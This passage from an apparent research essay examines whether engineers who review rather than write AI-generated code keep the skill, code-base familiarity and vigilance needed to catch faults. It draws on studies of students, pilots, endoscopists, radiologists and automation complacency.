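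People can form a model of a program without writing it, but they probably need to work actively with it. AI-written code makes this harder because there may be no original programmers to ask. Naur believed it was so difficult to build a theory of an existing program that, once the original team had gone, a new team should usually discard the code and solve the problem afresh. A company whose agents write most of its code would find that advice hard to follow.

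### Reading and writing skill go together

Studies of students seem to offer firmer evidence that judging depends on writing. Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, analysed the exam papers of 38 students at the end of their first semester of Java. The exam tested three relevant skills:

- Tracing, in which students worked out by hand what value a piece of code would produce.
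- Explaining, in which they described in plain English what a piece of code did as a whole.
- Writing, in which they produced short pieces of code, such as one that made up a "hip hop name" from a pet's name and parts of the student's first name and mother's maiden name.

Code-writing scores had a correlation of 0.56 with both tracing and explaining scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with tracing was strongest for code containing loops, at 0.63. Together, scores for tracing loops and explaining code accounted for 46 percent of the variation in writing scores.

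These are substantial correlations for an exam, but Lopez and colleagues interpreted them as consistent with a hierarchy in which students learn to trace and explain code before they can write it. For the argument about validators to hold, something like the reverse would have to be true, with reading depending on writing. Lopez and colleagues also warned against treating the arrows in their diagram as evidence of causation, and suggested that general reasoning ability might explain part of the connection.

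A much larger study, *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022), used four exams from an introductory Python course with more than 600 students. It compared hundreds of ways in which tracing, explaining, writing and putting lines of code in order might predict one another. Across the four exams, 29 arrangements tied for the best fit, but none was best on more than one exam, and the direction of the links varied. Among the 151 arrangements that put writing last, the one based on Lopez's study ranked anywhere from 9th to 125th, depending on the exam. Fowler and colleagues concluded that the skills are closely related but that exam scores from a single moment can't show which one helps the others.

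Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that writing code maintains the ability to read it. Students who study harder will tend to do better at both. Practice at reading may also improve writing. Fowler and colleagues describe a study by Kumar in which students wrote code with better syntax after practising tracing. An exam also compares different people at one moment, while the argument about validators is about how the same person changes after she stops writing code. These students were all still learning to program. To test the claim, researchers would need to take competent programmers, have some of them stop writing code but continue reviewing it, and compare how well both groups review later.

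Even so, the student research is now cited in the debate about AI. *Rethinking Programming Skills in the Age of Generative AI* (Bolici, Crowston and colleagues, 2026) says that people typically think interpreting code depends on being able to write it, and cites Lopez's study for this. Earlier, the paper cites the same study for the opposite order, in which reading is the prerequisite for writing. Interpreting code may well depend on being able to write it, but Lopez's study is not evidence that it does.

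### Forgetting how to write a solution

Skills generally fade without use, though at very different rates (see the next section). This section is about whether the ability to judge code fades along with the ability to write it. *Stack Underflow* (Malouf, 2026) describes the author's own case, in which he may have lost the ability to write code but kept the ability to judge it. Malouf is a software engineer at a large technology company who has been coding for more than ten years and now hands much of his work to an AI agent. He took a coding test, partly for fun and partly to see whether he still could. The problem was simple. He could describe the solution and could even have taught it, but he couldn't implement it and gave up.

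The abilities he kept sound closer to what a reviewer needs than the ones he lost. This pattern is common in other skills too. People who haven't spoken French for years can often understand far more than they can say, because recognising a word is easier than recalling it. By the same logic, an engineer who can no longer write a retry loop from memory might still notice that the payment key is in the wrong place.

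But nobody gave Malouf a faulty solution to review, so his essay can't show that his judgement is intact. Many bugs are in exactly the details he had forgotten. Reviewers also have to think of problems that aren't in front of them. To find the double charge in the payment example, the reviewer has to think of a case that neither the specification nor the tests mention, which is more like writing code than reading it. If validation relies heavily on this kind of thinking, the ability to validate may fade along with the ability to write code, even in someone who can still follow every line.

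### Editors, inspectors and coaches

Plenty of people judge work they don't produce. An editor can improve a novel without ever having written one, a building inspector can reject wiring without having installed any for years, and a retired basketball player can coach someone else's shot. These are good counterexamples to the claim that only people who currently do the work can judge it, but they don't show that these people judge as well as they would if they also did the work. Each example also differs from code review in an important way.

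An editor's reaction as a reader is evidence of a novel's quality because novels are meant to be read, but code that reads beautifully can still charge a customer twice when it runs. Editors also often rewrite the sentences they object to, which in software would count as hands-on contact. Building inspectors largely compare work with written rules, which in software is mostly verification and would have missed the double charge. Many inspectors have also worked in a building trade. Coaches get frequent feedback on their judgement from matches, whereas a reviewer who approves a faulty retry may not hear about it for months.

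Of these comparisons, only the basketball one is based on an experiment. *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) compared professional players with novices and with coaches and sports journalists, who had watched a comparable amount of basketball. Each group watched free throws on film, with the film stopped at different points, and predicted whether the ball would go in. The players predicted earlier and more accurately than the other groups. Their advantage appeared before the ball left the shooter's hands, which suggests that they were reading the shooter's body movements.

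Aglioti and colleagues also stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement and measured how people's muscles responded. Players and experienced watchers both responded more strongly while watching basketball shots. When a shot was going to miss, only the players showed an additional response at a particular moment. That response apparently came from having made the movement themselves, since years of watching had not produced it in the others.

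If this carried over to software, people who only read code would miss errors that people who write it would catch. There are several reasons to doubt that it does:

- The players were judging a body movement they had practised themselves, in a fraction of a second. A reviewer judges what a program will do, and knowing how it feels to type a loop won't help with that. She can also take her time, run the code and look again.
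- Predicting a single free throw is only a small part of a coach's job. Coaches may be better than players at judging technique over a season, which the experiment didn't test.
- Professional players aren't a random group. Some of them may have been unusually good at reading movement before they ever trained.
- The study compared players with people who mainly watch. It didn't follow players after they retired, so it can't show whether the advantage fades when they stop.

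Long experience of watching something done doesn't guarantee the same judgement as experience of doing it, even for experts who feel at home in the subject. Experiments with programmers are needed to find out whether this is true of code.

### What practitioners believe

Developers disagree about what reviewing does to their skills. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) maps this disagreement. The researchers collected 38,709 articles, blog posts and Reddit discussions and randomly sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the claims in each one and attached a quotation to every label. It did this in three roles, one neutral, one alert to harm from AI and one alert to benefits, so that both sides would appear. The researchers then assembled the claims by hand into a causal model with 26 factors and 67 relationships.

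The model includes both sides of the argument about validators. One side is that people who closely study an agent's pull requests get better at spotting subtle bugs. The other is that reviewing takes time away from coding, so their coding skill declines, which makes them worse at reviewing.

An engineer who replaces ten hours of writing code a week with ten hours of reviewing it gains one kind of practice and loses another. The overall effect depends on how closely she reads and how much her reviewing relies on being able to write, and nobody has compared the gain with the loss. Practitioners report that reviewers start to skim when they have a lot of AI-written code to review. If she skims, she would lose practice at writing and gain little from reviewing.

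As agents produce more code, reviewers concentrate on its purpose and architecture and leave the individual lines to automatic checks. Some practitioners also claim, according to Agarwal and colleagues, that this weakens people's understanding of the code even when they review it attentively. If so, it would help explain how someone like Malouf could keep the outline of a solution and lose the details.

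None of this tests whether the claims are true. Agarwal and colleagues call their model "a *proposed* explanatory theory, not a validated one". They point out that their sources overrepresent vocal early adopters, include companies with something to sell, and may be partly AI-written. The number in the title also makes the evidence sound stronger than it is, because it counts documents, about 430 of which yielded no usable claims. A thousand people repeating a plausible idea wouldn't make it more likely to be right. The study is useful because it states the competing claims precisely enough to test.

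### People who stopped and people who never started

Agarwal and colleagues quote practitioners to support the claim that less coding weakens review, but two of them are worried about different people. One asks, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?", which is about someone who has never learned. The other warns that skills atrophy when people write less code by hand, which can only happen to someone who has already learned.

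For example, one engineer who approves pull requests at the online shop might still write part of the payment system every week. This keeps her general skill in regular use, though she may know little about the parts that agents now maintain. Another might have written payment systems for twenty years and stopped last winter. Whether she can still judge the code depends partly on how quickly her knowledge of what can go wrong fades and whether reviewing is enough to maintain it.

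The third joined straight from university and has only ever approved agents' work. She has little skill to lose, so research on how skills fade barely applies to her. She needs to know whether a person can learn to judge code by reviewing it, perhaps with some debugging guided by someone experienced, as Naur recommended for newcomers.

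## How fast do skill and familiarity fade without practice?

An experienced engineer who stops coding may lose both her general programming skill and her knowledge of her employer's code. Psychologists have studied the loss of general skills for decades, but hardly ever in programmers. There is much less research on how developers forget a particular code base, and it relies mostly on what they say they remember and on records of who changed which file.

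### Skills after a break

In a typical experiment on skill fade, people learn a task, take a test, stop practising for a while and then take the test again. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined the results of many such experiments in a meta-analysis. They started with about 3,600 references, found most of them unsuitable, and ended up with 178 separate results covering 8,719 people. For each result, they divided the change in the average score by the standard deviation (the spread of scores) to compare tasks scored in different ways.

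On average, people lost 0.95 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after the break did worse than about 83 percent of people had done straight after training. The loss varied with the length of the break:

| Time without practice | Results | People | Average loss in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | 45 | About 0 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 3,325 | 1.01 |
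| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 680 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 766 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 2,656 | 0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 302 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 670 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 275 | 1.27 |

(The abstract gives a loss of 1.4 for breaks of more than a year, which doesn't match the 1.27 in the detailed results. Arthur and colleagues also say that people then performed at less than 92 percent of their earlier level, which sounds like a small decline. But a loss of 1.4 standard deviations means that the average person fell below the level that about 92 percent of people had reached after training, which is a large one.)

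Longer breaks tended to go with larger losses, but not consistently. People lost less after one to three months than after a week, probably because researchers used different tasks for different lengths of break. Half of the results come from breaks of a week or less, and only three come from breaks of more than a year. The table is good evidence that unused skills fade, but not a reliable way to estimate how much an engineer loses in her first year without writing code.

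The loss also depended on the type of task. People lost 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 on physical ones. They lost 1.00 on tasks scored for accuracy but only 0.32 on tasks scored for speed. Code review is cognitive and depends on accuracy, so both comparisons suggest that skill at it fades relatively fast. However, Arthur and colleagues pooled breaks of all lengths in these comparisons, and more than half of the cognitive results came from a single category of artificial task, so some of the difference may be due to break length or to those tasks.

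The experiments also measured complete disuse. Arthur and colleagues counted mental rehearsal as practice, so they excluded studies in which people did it during the break. An engineer who reads about another company's payment failure and wonders whether her own system would have survived it is rehearsing mentally. She may lose less than these figures suggest, even if she writes no code.

Without practice, people lost almost as much on recognition tests (0.85 standard deviations) as on recall tests (0.96). This weakens the hope that people who forget how to write a solution can still recognise a good one. Each loss is measured from that test's own starting point, so recognition may always be easier than recall, even if it fades nearly as fast. However, only 19 of the results used recognition tests, and none of those tests resembled spotting a misplaced payment key.

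The biggest unknown for experienced validators is how much their long practice protects their skills from fading. Earlier reviewers of this research thought that how thoroughly people first learned a skill had the most influence on how much they retained. Experimenters study this through overlearning, in which people keep practising after they can do the task. Schendel and Hagman found that people who got more of this extra practice at taking apart and reassembling a machine gun lost less of the skill. But Arthur and colleagues could say little about the effect of overlearning, because only 30 of the 178 results they analysed came with any information on it, and the amounts were too similar.

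Bahrick found that people who had some training before an experiment retained more in the long run than people who hadn't, although both groups were equally good at the end of the course. If code review works the same way, a newcomer and a veteran who find the same number of seeded faults in a hiring test may not do equally well a year later. The finding also means that experiments on people who stopped training after their first success probably overstate how fast a veteran's skill fades.

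### How long until half is gone

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) is a much larger meta-analysis, with 1,344 results from 457 reports, and it treats the length of a break as continuous instead of sorting breaks into groups. It covers skills at procedures that involve some physical movement. Without use, people lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed they had gained after about 13 months. For example, someone whose training raised their score from 40 correct answers to 80 would drop back to 60 after about 6.5 months.

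A refresher twice a year may not be the right schedule for validators, because reviewing code involves almost no physical skill. The evidence on cognitive tasks suggests that reviewing skill might fade faster than that schedule assumes, while the evidence on overlearning suggests that an experienced engineer's would fade more slowly. We can't tell from these studies which effect is larger.

Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found more decay after longer disuse and on tasks with greater cognitive demands. The effect of a fixed sequence of steps, as in preflight checks, is less clear. This meta-analysis found that skill at fixed-sequence tasks faded more than skill at open-ended ones, while Arthur and colleagues found that it faded less. Arthur and colleagues had expected it to fade more, and suspected that the open-ended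 tasks in their data looked worse because so many of them were cognitive.

### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

People in these experiments stopped doing the task altogether, but validators still work with software every day, even though an agent now writes the code they used to write. Airline pilots have been in a similar position for decades. They fly regularly, but automation does most of the steering and navigating.

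In an older experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient at flying by instruments, had them stop flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps and picturing where the aircraft was.

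Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who had never stopped flying. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows pilots which way to steer) switched off. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer, although all 16 had learned to do it.

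The 16 pilots still handled the aircraft well. On the arrival, with the autopilot and flight director off, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses. They missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 7 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, which was not a significant difference. They had more trouble abandoning a landing and climbing away, mainly when they steered by hand with the flight director on. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds that way, compared with 2 of 32 when they steered by hand with the flight director off. These results show no sign of a collapse in skill, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate decline.

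Navigating without the computer went much worse, and only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Almost all could operate the equipment, with 15 of the 16 tuning the beacon correctly and 15 flying to it. The errors came later, when they had to work out where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Four read an altitude aloud from their chart but never descended to it.

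The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns pilots of such failures:

- When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Eleven checked it against the other instruments, 13 worked out the problem, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.
- When a heading indicator gave a false reading, 15 remarked on it, ten checked other instruments and nine worked out what had failed.
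- When every airspeed reading in the cockpit became wrong, 15 identified the problem, but 15 also flew slowly enough to set off the warning that comes before a stall (a loss of lift). Half of the pilots set it off four or more times.

The pilots usually noticed that something was wrong but had more trouble identifying the problem and preventing its consequences. Those who said they practised such failures in their airline's regular training did no better, perhaps because that training repeats a few familiar failures.

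These results are evidence that the pilots had weak cognitive skills, but they are less convincing evidence that those skills had faded. Casner and colleagues didn't test the pilots earlier in their careers, and had no comparison group of pilots who regularly navigated without the computer. Some of the 16 may never have been good at navigating without it. The loss of skill in Mengelkoch's experiment is more certain, because he and his colleagues knew what their pilots could do before the break.

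### Does recent practice matter more than experience?

Other studies compare pilots who often fly by hand with pilots who rarely do. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had pilots fly a demanding exercise by hand while an examiner graded them. A significant proportion flew poorly. How well they flew, and especially how well they held their speed, depended on how much they had flown by hand recently, not over the longer term. Casner and colleagues cite a 2010 article from this research, by Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues, for the view that such pilots are somewhat rusty but make few serious errors.

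Skill fade can matter, though. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 whose crew chose to land by hand at East Midlands airport in fairly good weather. They forgot to select one of the flight computer's modes and ended up slightly too high, which they should have been able to correct. But the pilot couldn't stabilise the approach, the aircraft lost too much speed and its tail hit the runway. Investigators considered his manual flying inadequate and a significant cause of the accident.

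The largest of these studies is by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*. A European airline randomly selected 126 of its pilots, who flew a simulated approach to Munich by hand, in gusty wind and with cloud down to 270 feet. Short-haul pilots land several times a week, while long-haul pilots may land only two or three times a month. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, a further analysis of the same flights, give the averages for each group:

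| Group | Pilots | Total flight hours | Landings in the past 30 days | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 | 24.4 |

Long-haul pilots had more total experience than short-haul pilots of the same rank, but they followed the ideal flight path less closely. Haslbeck and Hoermann concluded that recent practice predicts this kind of precision better than total flight hours or the time since flight school. If the same were true of code review, recent practice would be a better predictor of reviewing skill than years spent writing code.

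But the pilots also differed in other ways. The short-haul group flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul group the larger A340, so the aircraft could account for some of the gap. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider it unlikely to matter much, because Airbus designed the two to handle alike. Long-haul pilots may also have tried less hard to correct small errors. In the later analysis, 57 percent of them mostly made frequent corrections to stay on the right descent path, compared with 78 percent of short-haul pilots. The rest more often let a small deviation continue, which saves effort. All of them had instructions to fly as accurately as possible, but some of the gap may still reflect a habit of tolerating small errors rather than an inability to correct them.

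Haslbeck and Hoermann found that hand-eye skill erodes, while Casner and colleagues found that it lasts, but they used different standards. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as being more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots were from the perfect path. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still stay well within Casner's limits. So whether a skill has "faded" depends partly on how bad someone has to get before it counts. A rusty code reviewer might take ten minutes longer to find the double charge, which is less serious than approving it and letting customers pay twice.

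### Which of these skills is like judging code?

Judging code is much closer to keeping track of an aircraft's position without a map display, which Casner's pilots found difficult, than to holding the aircraft steady in gusty wind. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating that mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work". A reviewer builds a similar picture when she follows a payment through the retry, the processor and the background job. Diagnosing an instrument failure also resembles review, because the pilot has to compare several sources of information and decide which one is wrong.

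This makes the numbers from Haslbeck and Ebbatson less relevant to validators. Both studies mainly measured how precisely pilots flew by hand. That takes some thought, but we can infer little from it about diagnosis. Casner's study is more relevant but has only 16 pilots. The aviation evidence suggests that thinking skills are more vulnerable than physical ones, which agrees with Arthur's meta-analysis, but it doesn't show how fast a reviewer's judgement would fade.

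Casner's study also suggests that reviewing a machine's work may do little to maintain the ability to do that work. Airline pilots are supposed to check the flight computer. When it calculates where to begin the descent, for instance, the crew should do a rough calculation of their own, and when it turns onto a new course, they should check the chart. The pilots in the study had spent hundreds of hours in the previous year in a job that included such checks, yet most struggled when they had to navigate themselves.

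How much skill the pilots lost may depend on how closely they monitored the automation. About every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked them whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who don't follow what the automation is doing lose more of their skill. But pilots whose minds wander easily might instead have done worse because they were distracted during the test. Many reviewers also get more practice than these pilots, who had not practiced navigating by beacon at all, because close reading exercises some of the skill reviewers want to keep.

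### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known evidence of AI weakening experts' judgement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors in Poland who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had done at least 2,000 of these examinations before getting an AI system that marks suspected adenomas on the screen during the procedure. They could use the system on some days but not on others.

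The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones, a fall of about a fifth (Lenharo, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026).

The task is a good match for code review in some respects. A doctor looks at a large amount of mostly normal material, tries to spot the part that isn't, and may never find out what she missed. The decline also concerns people who were already experts, unlike most of the experiments on developers. However, the study can't show that AI caused it:

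- The doctors weren't divided at random into some who got AI and others who didn't. Anything else that changed between the two periods could have lowered the rate.
- The two periods involved different patients. Nobody knew how many of them really had adenomas, so doctors may have found fewer because there were fewer to find. (A seeded fault avoids this problem, since the experimenter knows it is there.)
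- The doctors may have been busier. Critics have pointed out that the clinics did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, and people in a hurry find less.

Even if AI was the cause, three months seems very quick for experts to lose a skill they had practised thousands of times, particularly as they still worked without AI on some days. It seems more likely that they looked less carefully. The researchers' explanation is that regular exposure to AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without it. Motivation and focus affect attention, so the study may be better evidence of dependence on a tool than of skill fade. Taking the AI away for a few weeks would help test this, because an almost immediate recovery in detection would mean the doctors had never lost the skill.

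Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Lenharo that more studies need to confirm the effect. It is too early to assume that using AI in medicine generally causes a drop of six percentage points, and there is even less reason to assume the same drop in software.

Lenharo also mentions a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When the accountants lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This looks more like real forgetting than the doctors' decline does, and accounting is cognitive work. But the study doesn't show when the accountants began to forget. It also concerns doing the work, so it doesn't show how well they could still have spotted an error in someone else's accounts.

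### Forgetting a code base

Familiarity could disappear even if skill didn't. An engineer who spends a year on another product may come back just as good a programmer but have forgotten why the shop has a background job for unpaid orders.

Psychologists often describe forgetting with a curve that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorised lists of nonsense syllables in the nineteenth century and tested himself at intervals. A common simplified form is

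R = exp(−t/s)

where R is the share a person still remembers, t is the time since she last dealt with the material, and s is the strength of the memory, in the same unit as t. When t equals s, she remembers about 37 percent. She is down to half somewhat earlier, at about 0.69 times s.

Suppose an engineer's memory of the checkout code has a strength of 60 days, a number chosen only for illustration. After 30 days without touching the code she would remember 61 percent, after 60 days 37 percent and after 180 days only 5 percent. With a strength of 180 days, she would still remember 37 percent after 180 days. The curve always has the same shape, so the practical questions are how large the strength is and what increases it. Repetition should increase it, so her memory of a file she has changed twenty times should fade more slowly than her memory of one she changed once.

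In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger and colleagues tested whether this curve fits developers. They asked 60 open-source developers how familiar they were with code they had worked on, and compared the answers with the projects' version histories, which record who changed what and when. They used the date of each developer's last change to determine t. They also examined whether developers knew code better if they had changed it more often or written more of it themselves. They concluded that the curve only partly applies to software development.

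That verdict is sensible because code differs from nonsense syllables. A developer who forgets the details of a function can work some of them out again from its name, the surrounding code or her knowledge of how such systems usually work. The curve, taken literally, also implies that almost nothing remains after a few years, but someone apparently still recognised the design of Naur's compiler after a decade. People probably forget the exact condition in a loop much sooner than the reason a component exists. If so, no single value of s can describe how well someone remembers a system.

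Another limitation of the study, which Oertel and colleagues mention in their review of this research, is that developers rated their own familiarity with the code. People may overestimate how well they remember a file, or assume they have forgotten it because they last opened it a year ago. In the second case, their ratings would track elapsed time more closely than their memory does. A later study by Krüger and Hebig also asked developers questions about their systems, which is a better test.

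### Estimating familiarity from changes

The forgetting curve also leaves out changes to the code. An engineer could remember the checkout perfectly as it was in January and be wrong about it in June, because her colleagues have rewritten it. Fritz and colleagues dealt with this in *A Degree-of-Knowledge Model to Capture Source Code Familiarity* (2010). Part of their model is a score for degree of authorship, which one can calculate from a version history:

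DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if she didn't. DL is the number of later changes she has made, and AC is the number made by other people. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each change by others count for less than the one before. The researchers chose the weights to match developers' own ratings of how well they knew the code, so this score also depends on self-assessment.

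Suppose an engineer creates the file that handles retries and then changes it ten times. Her score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 1.64, or 6.03. If five colleagues then make ten changes each, her score falls by 0.321 × ln(51), or 1.26, to 4.77. The first ten of those fifty changes lower it by 0.77 and the other forty by only 0.49. She could offset all fifty with eight more changes of her own.

| Developer | FA | DL | AC | Score |
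|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author, after ten changes of her own | 1 | 10 | 0 | 6.03 |
| The author, after fifty more changes by colleagues | 1 | 10 | 50 | 4.77 |
| One of the five colleagues, who made ten changes each | 0 | 10 | 50 | 3.67 |
| The author, if an agent made the fifty changes under her name | 1 | 60 | 0 | 14.23 |

By this score, the author still knows the file better than any of her colleagues, although they made five sixths of the changes. That could be right, since she decided how the file should work. But the formula has no term for time, so her score would still be 4.77 if she had made her last change five years ago and her colleagues had made theirs this month. A realistic estimate would have to account for both how long someone has been away, which the authorship score leaves out, and how much the code has changed since, which the forgetting curve leaves out.

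Coding agents cause a more serious problem, because developers often submit an agent's work under their own name and the version history counts it as theirs. In the last row of the table, an agent has made all fifty changes and the author has approved them. Even if she read none of them, her score rises to 14.23, about three times what it would be if colleagues had made the same changes. The forgetting curve would also overestimate how much she remembers, because every change by the agent would reset the time since her last contact to zero, and a long list of changes would look like repetition that strengthens her memory.

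A company that uses such records to choose reviewers would send the retry code to someone who barely knows it, and might think it has several experts on a system that nobody understands. Labelling agents' changes in the version history would prevent the worst of these mistakes, but it wouldn't settle how much credit the developer deserves. Treating the agent as a colleague would give too little credit to a developer who planned the change and tested it carefully. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, prompted code came between self-written and unseen code, so an agent's change should probably count for more than a colleague's and less than one of the developer's own, depending on how closely she was involved.

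The authorship score also doesn't count reading. A reviewer who has studied all fifty changes line by line gets no credit unless she edits the file. Fritz and colleagues' full model partly corrects this by also counting how often a developer has opened and edited the code in her editor, but it misses reviews done on a web page. It would be safer to ask the engineer what happens when a payment gets no response, and see whether she mentions the background job.

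### The study that is missing

No long-term study appears to have followed experienced developers after they stopped writing code. The closest evidence comes from pilots who still fly, doctors who still examine patients, and accountants who lost their software. None of these people were evaluating programs.

Such a study would need to test people on both their own company's code and code they had never seen, because a decline only on their company's code would suggest they had lost familiarity rather than skill. It would have to give them enough time and a reason to look carefully. Otherwise, complacency could look like forgetting, as it may have in the colonoscopy study. The study should also measure how quickly people recover. *Procedural skill retention and decay* stresses that researchers need to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during a test, but both matter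 equally to an employer. If the engineer who stopped coding last winter regains her old standard after two days of debugging, her employer can let her skill lapse and refresh it when necessary. If she needs three months, her employer has to refresh it before something breaks.

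## Do validators look less carefully when the AI is usually right?

An engineer with all the skill and familiarity she needs can still approve a change that charges customers twice. She may skip the faulty line, or read it and see what she expected to see. If a colleague told her the change contained a serious fault, she might find it in five minutes.

Most of what researchers know about such misses comes from studies of people who supervise automatic systems or search images for something rare. Studies of how reviewers treat AI-written code are newer and mostly count approvals and comments, because nobody knows how many faults the reviewers missed.

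### When a machine checks first

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four half-hour sessions, each person steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions. The person was supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some people, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

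Among people who also had other work to do, those monitoring an automated routine that always behaved the same way were, after about 20 minutes, substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine kept switching its behavior. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the malfunctions very efficiently with either kind of routine, so the malfunctions weren't too hard to see.

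The routine is like a test suite or an AI reviewer, which catches some faults and leaves the rest to a person. Validators are usually in the harder of the two situations because they have other work besides reviewing. But the experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and the steady group included people whose routine performed poorly throughout, so it isn't direct evidence that people look less carefully because a machine is usually right. An agent that occasionally fails in an obvious way might keep its reviewers more alert than one that makes the same few subtle mistakes every week.

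*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of research, concluded that complacency and automation bias, the tendency to rely on imperfect automated advice, affect experts as well as beginners. Complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. An engineer shows automation bias if she approves retry code because no test failed, or if she changes sound code because an AI reviewer objected to it. Training and instructions don't prevent this bias, which also affects teams, so adding a second reviewer may help less than a company expects.

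These conclusions come from work done long before coding agents existed. They rule out "simple practice", meaning that monitoring for longer won't by itself make people vigilant, but more carefully designed practice might still help.

### Missing what is rare

Someone who isn't busy with anything else may still miss faults because there are so few of them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered, overlapping images, and found that they became much less accurate when the tools seldom appeared. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* summarises the usual explanation, which is that people learn how long it is worth searching. If they hardly ever find anything, they inspect less of each image before deciding that nothing is there, so they respond faster and miss more.

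Specialists also miss more problems in their normal work when those problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the workload of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later examined all 100 cases in a session where half of the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers during normal hospital work and 12 percent of the same cancers in the later session, according to the summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

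The radiologists had the skill to see these cancers, or they would have missed them in both settings. They probably did worse in the clinic because cancer is rarer there, though there may be other reasons. People in a special session can guess that someone is testing them. They may also call more images suspicious when they expect to find cancer, which catches more tumours but causes more false alarms.

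One of the researchers estimates in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses. The same article says that people have little voluntary control over this effect, so reminding themselves that the search is important doesn't help much. If this applies to code, telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to change much.

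Fleck and Mitroff (2007) disputed that rare targets are so hard to find. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, they argued that people in these experiments often noticed the target but had already answered, because they had got used to answering quickly. When people could correct their last answer, they caught their mistakes. Reviewers can sometimes do the same by withdrawing an approval before the change is merged. But this only helps reviewers who have seen the fault, and according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, more than a third of radiologists' misses happen because they never look at the area around the cancer.

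A particular kind of fault can be far rarer than faults in general. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search luggage. Each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points, and players did extremely badly on the rarest items. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that cancer may be present in about one mammogram in a hundred, while any given sign of it can be ten times rarer. Similarly, one agent-written change in a hundred might have a fault, but a reviewer could go years without seeing a particular one, such as a payment key inside a retry loop.

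Code review differs from all of these searches because there may be no suspicious spot to look at. A tumour or a weapon is somewhere in the picture, but the double charge comes partly from a case that nobody wrote down. She also has to reason about the code, which takes more than looking at it. The percentages from radiology therefore don't carry over. The basic mechanism probably does, because someone who has checked forty sound changes has learned that the next ten minutes of thinking will probably turn up nothing.

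### Approving more and commenting less

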